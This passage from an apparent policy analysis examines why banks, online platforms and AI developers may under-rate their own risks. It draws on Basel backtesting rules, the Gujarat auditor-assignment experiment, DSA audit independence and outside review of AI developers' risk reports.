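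The biggest threat to this interpretation is that some banks were unprepared for the financial crisis. Such a bank would lose capital and have a bad model in the same quarters without misreporting anything. Begley and colleagues tried to separate misreporting from unpreparedness by using the penalty rules. Supervisors leave a bank alone if it has up to four excesses in a year, and scrutinise its model from the fifth. A bank with four in the past nine months will probably reach the fifth anyway, so it has less reason to be careful than a bank with three. Banks with fewer than four went on to average 0.28 excesses in the next quarter, and banks with four or more averaged 2.38. Among banks closer to this cutoff, the figures were 0.50 and 2.48.

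Only 24 observations were above the line, though. Turbulent markets also persist, so a bank with many recent excesses would expect more of them. And each excess after the fifth still raises the multiplier, so those banks still have some reason to be careful. When Begley and colleagues left out the crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the effect of equity became indistinguishable from zero once they controlled for lasting differences between banks and for market-wide changes. There is good evidence that low equity predicts a low rating in a crisis, but only weak evidence that it does so in ordinary years.

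They also found that value-at-risk, which normally rises after volatile markets, rose less at banks with little equity. Those banks may have understated their risk by using their discretion over how much weight to give recent volatility, a choice that a reviewer could defend.

### Approval of a model and weak supervision

A third group of studies looks at banks' average risk weight, which is risk-weighted assets divided by total assets. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's internal models, its average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points, from about 51.5% to 48.6%. For the average bank, that raised the capital ratio from about 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

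A fall was to be expected, since the Basel reform partly aimed to reward better risk measurement. The banks might also have moved into safer assets, or their models might have been honestly wrong. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested these explanations. The fall was concentrated among banks with less capital. It disappeared when they controlled for loan type and year, but few banks had reported the necessary details, so the sample shrank to 148 observations. Loans at the weaker banks did not go bad more often after approval, which counts against simple modelling mistakes. However, a weak bank may also delay admitting that a loan has gone bad.

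Banks that later failed or needed a rescue provide more direct evidence. Among those without approved models, the average risk weight rose before the collapse, as it should when risk is growing. Among those with approved models, it did not rise, and at the weakly capitalised ones it fell.

Mariathasan and Merrouche measured supervision with a World Bank index of the legal rules on external auditors, such as whether they must report misconduct to the supervisor. They also counted how many banks with internal models each country's supervisor had to oversee. Risk weights fell less where the audit rules were stronger and more where the supervisor had many such banks. Both measures are crude, and countries with many such banks differ in other ways, including what their banks own. The main definition of "low capital" was also broad. It covered every bank less than one standard deviation above the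 average, which is probably most of them. A stricter split at the average gave the same result.

Later studies also link low risk weights to lenient supervision. *Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models* (Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues, 2021) found that the average risk weight at 52 listed European banks fell from about 50% in 2007 to 35% in 2019. It fell more in countries with lax regulation and stayed stable or rose where supervision was strict. *Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (2018), a study of 121 euro-area banks, found that internal models lowered risk weights by more than default rates justified, especially on loans to companies and households and on loans in the bank's home country. It attributes this to national supervisors being lenient with local banks. But banks also know their home market best, so better information could explain some of the difference.

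However, the same study cites work by Barakova and Palvia finding that American banks' risk weights closely followed how their loans performed. Bruno, Marino and Nocera (2021), in *Internal Ratings, Non-Performing Loans, and Bank Opacity*, found that analysts forecast a bank's earnings more accurately when it used internal models more, probably because the rules make it disclose more. This benefit was weaker at banks with little capital. Internal ratings can therefore be informative overall but least reliable at these banks, which most need the ratings to be low.

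### Errors that nobody intended

A company can rate its risk too low without a motive, because several common honest errors lower ratings more often than they raise them.

The clearest predictor of a rating that is too low is an assumption that a safeguard works, because if the assumption is wrong, the risk can only be higher than the rating. Suppose a company rates its residual risk on the basis that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If 5% of those requests never pass through the filter, about 6% get through (the 5% plus 1% of the other 95%). The risk is then about six times what the company assumed, and testing the filter would not reveal this. Anthropic's filter gap on its contractor platforms was an error of this kind.

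A rating also tends to become too low if it isn't updated when the product changes, because a new feature more often adds a way to cause harm than replaces a riskier feature. One example is X's narrow account of fake intimate images after it added its Grok chatbot. The DSA requires companies to reassess risks before a critical launch, but this is a limited remedy because the company first decides whether a launch is critical.

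Generic data can make a rating too high or too low. If 5% of products on all marketplaces are illegal, a marketplace that uses this average will overstate its risk if its own rate is 2% and understate it if its rate is 8%. But the safer marketplace has a reason to measure its own rate and publish the lower figure, while the other has a reason to keep the average. The first rating would then be accurate and the second too low, even though neither company invented a number. Temu relied on sector-wide information even though there was evidence about its own service, including public reports and testing, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). ECB inspectors found a similar problem in banks that estimated losses on large loans without representative data.

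When the cut-offs between tiers are undefined, staff may have to choose between two tiers that both fit, as often happened with X's "managed" and "defined" controls. AI developers have the same difficulty with capability thresholds. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* reports that Anthropic, after two and a half years of using its framework, listed the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold among its main lessons. Vague cut-offs don't favour either tier by themselves, but they allow the incentive described above to influence the rating and make it hard to show that the rating is wrong.

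An incentive can also leave a company's ratings too low overall without anyone deliberately lowering one. Suppose a company mistakenly sets ten ratings too high and ten too low. If staff recheck only the ratings that look costly or surprising, they will correct the ten high ones and leave the ten low ones. Anthropic's follow-up to its February staff survey was a small example of one-sided checking. Statistical studies of banks cannot distinguish selective checking from deliberate under-rating, since both would increase when capital is scarce. A supervisor who finds such a pattern should therefore ask which ratings the bank rechecked, as well as who set them.

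### Whether the bank predictors carry over

Nobody has run a comparable regression on platforms or AI developers, so the best available evidence is a few cases, most of which were discovered because a regulator or reviewer had reason to look.

The gain from a lower rating is less direct outside banking. A low rating helps a platform argue that it needs fewer safeguards, and the platform avoids publishing an admission that opponents could use. The cheapest way to get one may be to collect little evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a marketplace saves €30 million a year by not testing products and has a 10% yearly chance of a fine. A fine of €200 million, the size of Temu's, has an expected cost of €20 million a year, so the marketplace saves money on average by skipping the tests. PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* notes that Temu's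 parent has revenues well into the tens of billions of dollars and that the legal ceiling is 6% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fine at the ceiling would be €3 billion. At the same 10% chance, its expected cost would be €300 million a year, ten times the saving.

AI developers gain most from a low rating when a model is near a threshold, because crossing one can require expensive safeguards before release. If developers shaded their ratings downward, many models should be rated just below a threshold and few just above it. Google DeepMind's two results between its alert and critical levels for cyberattacks fit this prediction, as does Anthropic's estimate of a research speed-up just short of a factor of two. But such results would also occur without any shading, because a steadily improving model has to pass through the range just below a threshold before crossing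 it.

The prediction about items that are hard to value implies that platforms under-rate harms such as lost sleep more than harms from unsafe chargers. This is difficult to test from cases, because some harms are easier for regulators to check than others. The only regulator's finding so far that a platform underestimated its risk concerns illegal products, which a regulator can buy and test.

Evidence that weak checking predicts ratings that are too low is also mixed. Temu's underestimate was in its first assessment, before any auditor or regulator had examined one. But several of X's residual ratings fell just after the Commission began investigating it, though better safeguards or X's new definitions could explain that.

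Several companies have acted against the incentive to rate their risks low. OpenAI has classified models as "High" without definitive evidence that they had reached that level. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before determining that the model required them, because it could no longer rule that out. It later raised its misalignment rating and corrected its February rating for biological and chemical weapons. Temu itself classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk.

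These cases show that companies do not always choose the lowest rating they could defend, but they are weaker evidence that companies have no incentive to do so. A developer may gain from a reputation for caution, and a higher category is less of a burden once the safeguards for it are nearly ready. Temu's high rating was also little burden, because the company did not act on it. Anthropic's case shows that a company can be cautious in one judgement and still under-rate the risk in the next. Its filters were missing from the contractor platforms starting in the month it adopted the stricter standard, so its category was cautious but its estimate of the remaining risk was too low.

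Having few companies would not by itself prevent a proper test. Plosser and Santos had 15 banks and Begley and colleagues had 16, fewer than the number of very large platforms, but both studies had repeated measurements on a common scale and a figure to compare them against. A regulator could draw platforms' ratings at random and have a second assessor redo each one from the company's full file without seeing the original rating. If under-rating occurred in 30% of cases where a higher tier would be expensive and in 10% of the others, about 60 independent ratings of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ratings from one company are not independent of each other, so the regulator would need more, spread over several years.

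The regulator would also need to know how much a rating one tier higher would have cost the company, which published reports don't include. Internal budgets for moderation, product testing or delayed launches would give a rough figure. The regulator could instead follow the European Banking Authority's example and ask risk teams at several companies to rate the same fictional service. This would show whether some teams consistently give low ratings, though a company might be more careful with a fictional service than with its own.

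Rule changes allow a cleaner comparison. Behn and colleagues could compare loans before and after supervisors approved a model because approvals came in stages. When a law attaches new duties to a tier or threshold, researchers could compare the ratings companies gave the same risk shortly before and after the change, and check both against outside ratings from the same dates. AI developers produce too few ratings for such statistics, but repeating METR's joint assessment of four developers over several periods would at least show whether a company's own rating falls further below the outside one when it is about to release a model.

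## Who chooses and pays the checker

A company that gains from a low risk rating may have influence over the outsider who checks the rating, if the company hires and pays the outsider and decides whether to renew the contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator, in which about half of the factories could no longer choose their own auditors.

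### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study's category hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while the work for a typical textile factory should have cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

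The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. An auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one rechecked.

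In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

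| | According to auditors | According to rechecks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented many readings. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, 73% of their readings were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of rechecks. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of rechecks.

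In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself over the whole experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell at the factories with the new audits, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the average fall comes from a few extreme readings at factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

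Accurate audits led only the dirtiest factories to clean up, probably because the regulator was much more likely to penalize them severely. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were threats of closure or orders to cut off power. Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, because they had too few factories to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself.

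Some evidence suggests that two other parts of the new system also helped. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, and there was no similar jump under the old system. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been rechecked at a factory under the old system also became more accurate at such factories, probably because they realised that rechecks could happen there too. The higher fee probably did little on its own, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money without doing the extra work.

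The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency still wins business even when the regulator rechecks some readings. An assigned auditor can still take a payment for a favourable report if nobody rechecks the readings.

Gujarat's regulator adopted the main changes across the state in 2015. According to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that funded the research, these included random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials have no discretion over who audits a factory. Factories pay the fixed fee themselves, an arrangement the experiment did not test, but they can't bargain over it or use it to reward a favourable report. Similarly, euro-area banks pay annual fees that fund the ECB's supervision, but the ECB decides who inspects them.

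### Auditor independence under the DSA

Under the DSA, the platform both chooses and pays its auditor. Article 37, as reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets these conditions:

- The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform.
- It must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited subjects in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
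- It must not have audited the platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics.

The platform must also give the auditor access to data and premises, answer its questions, and not influence the audit. But under the European Commission's detailed audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform itself checks whether an auditor meets the conditions before hiring it. The two also agree on how to resolve disputes. They must attach their contract to the audit report, so readers can at least check it for unusual terms.

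| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat experiment | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Random draw | Platform |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Platform |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, then tied to accuracy | Negotiated, but can't depend on the result |
| Routine rechecks | Almost none | 20% of readings | None required |
| Longest run with one client | 3 years | New draw each year | 10 years |

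The DSA resembles Gujarat's old system on these points, but has a looser limit on consecutive years. Its ban on fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct reward for leniency, because an auditor that fears losing next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Existing business with the platform adds to the problem, and the Commission's rules don't exclude a firm that audits its financial accounts. Scott (2024) noted in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* that many of the first auditors already had relationships with the platforms.

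While the DSA was still a proposal, the Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (June 2021) recommended separating auditing from consulting, so that auditors would not give good results to protect their consulting work. It also proposed that an industry-wide fund pay the auditors, who would rotate between platforms. The final Act includes a limited version of the separation but not the fund.

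The Gujarat results may not carry over fully to platforms. A second auditor can check whether a factory's emissions reading is correct, but risk to civic debate has no correct reading. Critics say DSA auditors accept the platform's definitions and test too little, but no one has shown that they invent evidence.

Duflo and colleagues also expect reforms to differ between markets. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, they suggest assignments of more than a year. Large audit firms may have more reputation to protect, which could help under the DSA, where EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. But Duflo and colleagues add that reporting in the United States did not stay reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated audit markets.

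### How X changed auditors

X's first DSA audit is the clearest case of an auditor criticising a platform's risk assessment and then losing the work. X hired FTI Consulting to audit the year to 23 August 2024. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI gave opinions on those duties despite the proceedings and, according to DSA Observatory, was the only first-round auditor to give negative ones.

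FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks, as Article 34(2) requires. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, without considering whether leaving the posts up also added to the risk. If a company counts only the benefits of a policy that both lowers and raises risk, its residual rating will tend to be too low.

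FTI also reached a negative conclusion on X's safeguards under Article 35(1). According to X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), FTI left some obligations out of its report because it lacked the evidence to give any level of assurance on them. One was the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment. FTI could not confirm that X had kept these documents or even created them.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35, saying that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. A possible disagreement over the law doesn't explain why X couldn't assess the effects of its own recommender system in the meantime.

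X replaced FTI with BDO, another accounting firm, for the next audit. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and gives no conclusion on the ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1).

| | FTI (2024) | BDO (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Factors behind X's risks, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keeping documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Positive or positive with comments |
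| Safeguards, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Overall opinion | Negative | "Negative (Qualified)" |

FTI and BDO both gave negative overall opinions, but for different reasons. FTI found that X had broken some of the rules. BDO wrote that its opinion was negative because it could not test the ten provisions, and would otherwise have been "positive with comments". BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of the 75 requirements it covered. Another 14 concerned events that had not happened during the period, such as certain kinds of dispute, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures.

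X may have had other reasons for the change, such as price. Replacing an auditor isn't suspicious in itself, and some EU audit rules require it after a number of years. But of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X had good reason to expect that BDO would withhold the opinions, because BDO belongs to an industry group that had published guidance to that effect. Whatever X's motive, the change removed the only negative opinions on risk assessment from the following year's audit.

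### Why auditors withhold opinions

The European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in its position paper that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round of audits, this led to disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence that would change their conclusion. BDO wrote that the proceedings suggested X might not be complying, but that it had not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons or criteria to identify all the relevant risks or design suitable tests. According to the DSA Observatory, auditors also worry about legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

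That worry has some basis. FTI concluded that X was giving researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires. As Scott pointed out, the Commission had already made the opposite preliminary finding. If FTI was wrong, it was too lenient. An auditor that tested researchers' access directly would have been less likely to be contradicted than one that relied on X's internal procedures.

Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 lets auditors skip an obligation because the Commission is investigating it. The need to protect sensitive information doesn't justify a disclaimer either, since the Act already lets a platform remove such information from the public version of the report.

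The auditors could answer that the law allows for some gaps. Article 37 requires an explanation when an auditor "was unable to audit certain specific elements", and the Commission's audit rules require the same when an auditor can't reach enough assurance. The dispute therefore depends on what "unable" means. An auditor who can't get a platform's documents is unable to audit it, but one who has the documents and suspects that the Commission has more has a weaker claim, because the rules require only a "high but not absolute" level of assurance.

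The rules also tell auditors to run tests when they have reasonable doubts about what a platform has told them, including doubts raised by outside warnings. A formal investigation seems to be such a warning, so it would be a reason for more testing. An auditor still worried about contradicting the Commission could publish its test results without a verdict, which would give the Commission and the public more evidence. By December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the disclaimers.

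Assigning auditors, as Gujarat did, would have stopped X from replacing FTI, but an assigned auditor that followed the industry guidance would still have given no opinion. To prevent that, the Commission would also need to state that an open investigation does not excuse an auditor from testing.

### How AI developers appoint reviewers

AI developers choose who reviews their risk ratings and mostly decide whether anyone does. Anthropic revised its safety framework in February 2026 to require outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The company appoints the reviewers, who should be experts in AI safety without major conflicts of interest, and gives them a complete or lightly redacted copy of the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect directors to its board, can also require an outside review. This takes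 one decision away from the managers whose rating is in question, but the reviewer isn't independent if those managers still choose the reviewer and what the reviewer may see.

Payment is less of a problem with METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's reports. METR does not accept payment from AI developers for this work, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. But it still needs their permission, and a developer could respond to a harsh review by not inviting METR again. This could give even an unpaid reviewer a reason to be gentle. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it also relies on voluntary arrangements to test models before release.

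Anthropic has so far responded to criticism very differently from X. METR found that the evidence for the February 2026 rating of automated research was inadequate, and Anthropic later let a METR team work inside the company for eleven weeks. This is a good sign about one developer's conduct, but such access depends on Anthropic continuing to allow it.

METR also has more control over publication than a DSA auditor, which hands its report to the platform to publish. For the February rating, METR released its review of the original text alongside its review of the expected revision. An appendix lists the differences between them, so readers could see what the company had changed after the criticism. METR promised to publish another review if the final text changed in ways that affected its opinion.

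The developer still controls the confidential evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of the November 2026 assessment. One remedy would be to let a second reviewer see the same unredacted material, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same chimneys as the auditors. A disagreement between the two reviewers would be informative even if the evidence stayed secret.

### What the law requires of outside assessors

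In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required independent audits of AI developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires disclosure instead. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, though it could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

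SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. California could therefore compare the two versions later, which outside readers can't do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the Californian model and also does not require an independent audit. A developer that complies with both laws will still choose its own assessors, if it uses any.

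The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside testing for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already shown to be acceptable. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

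The company must also send the EU's AI Office any available reports from the outside evaluators, or links to them, as far as confidentiality allows. It must let the evaluators control the publication of their findings. These rules protect a critical evaluator better than the DSA's arrangement does, but the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The company still chooses the evaluator, and there is no random assignment or routine rechecking. The outside testing covers the model's behaviour and abilities, so an evaluator could do everything the code asks without judging whether the company put the risk in the right tier.

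## Penalties for wrong ratings and floors under them

An outside check that finds a rating too low changes little unless the company is penalized. Bank regulators impose an automatic penalty for errors in one kind of estimate, the value-at-risk that banks calculate for their trading positions. Errors in loan ratings take years to show, so regulators have also limited how far low estimates can reduce the capital a bank must hold against its loans.

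### The test of trading models

If a bank reports a value-at-risk of €10 million and loses €12 million the next day, that day is an "exception". Losses should exceed the value-at-risk on only 1% of days, so an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days. Every quarter, the supervisor counts the exceptions over the past 12 months and puts the model in the green, yellow (now called amber) or red zone.

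The zone affects the multiplier that turns the bank's risk estimate into a capital charge. The table compares the original multipliers, from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), with the current ones, from its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase over the minimum |
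|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The bank has to compare each day's estimate with its actual profit or loss and with what it would have made or lost if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. Lucky trades during the day can hide a bad estimate in the first result but not the second. The supervisor uses whichever result gives more exceptions. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its score by leaving out data.

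An accurate model can still land in the yellow zone by bad luck. If days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the chances of zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more about 10.8% of the time. The next table gives the chances for models that cover fewer days than they should. The second column assumes that trading results follow a bell curve.

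| Days the model really covers | How far its value-at-risk is too low | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off works well. Moving it from five exceptions to seven would cut false alarms from 10.8% to 1.4%, but the chance of missing a model that covers only 97% of days would rise from 12.8% to 37.5%. The Committee therefore created a middle zone in which the bank can explain its exceptions. In the 1996 version, the supervisor should presume that the multiplier rises unless the bank shows that its model is sound. Exceptions count most against the bank when they come from a mistake in its systems, and least when they come from a sudden change in the markets. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier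 automatically and may also stop the bank from using the model.

### Why the multiplier barely deters

The Committee set the increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days. On a bell curve, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded on 2% of days, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.4. This roughly cancels the capital the bank saved by using the faulty model, without adding a punishment.

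Suppose two banks each have a true value-at-risk of €100 million. One reports it accurately, and the other reports €81 million, which covers losses on 97% of days. The table averages the original multipliers, weighting each by the probability of its number of exceptions.

| | Accurate bank | Under-reporting bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value-at-risk | €100 million | €81 million |
| Charge at the minimum multiplier of 3 | €300 million | €243 million |
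| Average extra charge for exceptions | €5 million | €51 million |
| Average total | €305 million | €294 million |

The under-reporting bank still holds about 4% less capital than the accurate one. Every increase in the multiplier would have to be about a quarter larger to make the two totals equal. The calculation assumes that days are independent and that the supervisor only applies the multiplier. In practice, a bank that repeatedly falls in the yellow or red zone can lose permission to use its model, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of closer supervision.

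### A theory of truthful reporting

In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) works out which penalties would lead a bank to report its risk truthfully. A bank invests one unit of money, and only the bank knows the probability ω that the investment will fail. It reports a probability ω′ to the regulator, which sets the share K(ω′) that the bank must fund with capital. If the investment fails, the bank also pays a penalty T(ω′). A bank that cares only about its average result receives

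1 − K(ω′) − ω × T(ω′)

Reporting slightly less risk lowers the capital requirement K but must raise the expected penalty by at least as much. In terms of slopes, K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω), where ω is the risk and T is the penalty. Because K rises with risk, T has to fall as the reported risk rises, so the heaviest penalties apply to the lowest reports, which save a bank the most capital.

Sizova illustrates this with a numerical example, though its failure rates are far higher than a real bank's. A bank that reports a 50% chance of failure must hold capital of 0.80 and pays a penalty of 0.40 if it fails. One that reports 25% must hold only 0.62 but pays 0.97 if it fails. For a bank whose true risk is 50%, the payoff from an honest report is 1 − 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0. The payoff from reporting 25% is 1 − 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.97, or about −0.11, so the bank does better by reporting honestly. If the penalty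 were 0.40 for every report, reporting 25% would yield 0.18, and the bank would understate its risk.

The Basel schedule only partly works this way. A bank that reports less risk tends to have more exceptions, which raises its multiplier. But the multiplier applies to the bank's own estimate, so with five exceptions, a bank that reports €100 million must hold an extra €40 million, while one that reports €80 million must hold an extra €32 million. The multiplier also stops rising at ten exceptions, so an eleventh doesn't increase the capital required of a bank already in the red zone.

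In the theory, banks that dislike risk more need smaller penalties. Sizova therefore interprets evidence that banks respond weakly to the Basel penalties as a sign that the Committee assumed banks were more cautious than they are. The theory also implies that a regulator that cuts penalties should raise capital requirements or supervise more closely. Sizova criticises the newer Basel rules for halving the increases in the multiplier. This criticism is weakened by the fact that the minimum multiplier also halved, from 3 to 1.5, so the increases are the same percentage of it as before. The current multiplier also applies to a different measure of risk, based on losses in a period of market stress.

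### How banks responded to penalties

To test the penalties, Sizova collected the changes that 17 banks in the US, Canada and Europe had disclosed in their trading models from 2002 to 2019. Of the 252 changes, 146 lowered the bank's capital requirement and 96 raised it. Where banks disclosed amounts, the average reduction was about $125 million and the average increase just over $50 million. Sizova estimated that exceptions added an average of at least $11 million to required capital each quarter, and concluded that the monetary penalty was negligible for most banks.

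The comparison between $125 million and $11 million exaggerates the gap. The $11 million is an average over all quarters, but supervisors' extra charges applied in only about 10% of them, so a bank facing a charge needed roughly $110 million on average. The savings figure comes from 11 banks since late 2013, while most of the exceptions occurred during the financial crisis. However, a looser model keeps saving capital until the bank changes it again, while an exception drops out of the count after a year, which widens the gap.

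A change that lowers capital isn't necessarily under-reporting, because the banks' models were too cautious on average, producing 0.38 exceptions a quarter when an accurate model would produce 0.63. However, the rate was about 0.1 before 2007, 1.1 from 2007 to 2010, and 0.2 afterwards. The models were cautious when caution cost banks little and too optimistic in the crisis, which matches what Begley and colleagues found.

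If the penalties worked, a bank with many exceptions should switch to a stricter model. Sizova estimated that each additional exception in the previous year made a bank 4 percentage points less likely to adopt a stricter model in a given quarter, and 10 points less likely to change its model at all. The estimate relies on differences in supervisors' legal powers combined with stock-market volatility to isolate the effect of exceptions, but volatility could also affect a bank's choice of model directly. An earlier version, Sizova (2021), used a slightly different sample and found that exceptions made a stricter model a little more likely. Because the direction of the effect changed between versions, the safest conclusion is that exceptions gave banks only a weak reason to improve their models.

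The 2021 version concludes that the penalties encourage under-reporting. In the 2022 version, Sizova concludes only that they fail to deter it, but finds that banks that changed models while already facing a higher multiplier then had about four times as many exceptions. This may be because a bank already penalized for its exceptions has less to lose from a few more. But market turbulence that causes one run of exceptions often lasts long enough to cause another, whatever the bank does.

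Sizova's results on supervision are more useful to a regulator. Where the supervisor had more staff per bank, banks that changed their models had fewer exceptions afterwards. Training for supervisors also seemed to reduce the problem at banks already facing a higher multiplier. Supervisors also have to be willing to apply the penalty. In the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic shook markets, the authorities in the US, the euro area and Switzerland disregarded exceptions. No model could have predicted the pandemic, but banks that expect leniency in a crisis have less reason to report accurately beforehand.

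### Floors under the estimates

Loans don't produce a result every day, so a supervisor can't count exceptions in the same way. Colliard argues that a rule that gets banks to report honestly may then have to make little use of the information in their models. Floors fit this argument because they limit how much a low estimate can reduce a bank's capital requirement, whether or not anyone can prove the estimate wrong.

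An input floor sets a minimum for one number in the capital formula. The latest Basel standard raises the minimum probability of default for a loan to a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. For a loan with a loss given default of 45% and two and a half years to run, this raises the minimum risk weight from about 14% to about 20%. Banks that estimate loss given default themselves must also use at least 25% for unsecured loans to companies.

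The PD floor is too low to correct the worst errors in the German data, because the loans that banks rated safest already had an average PD of 0.06%.

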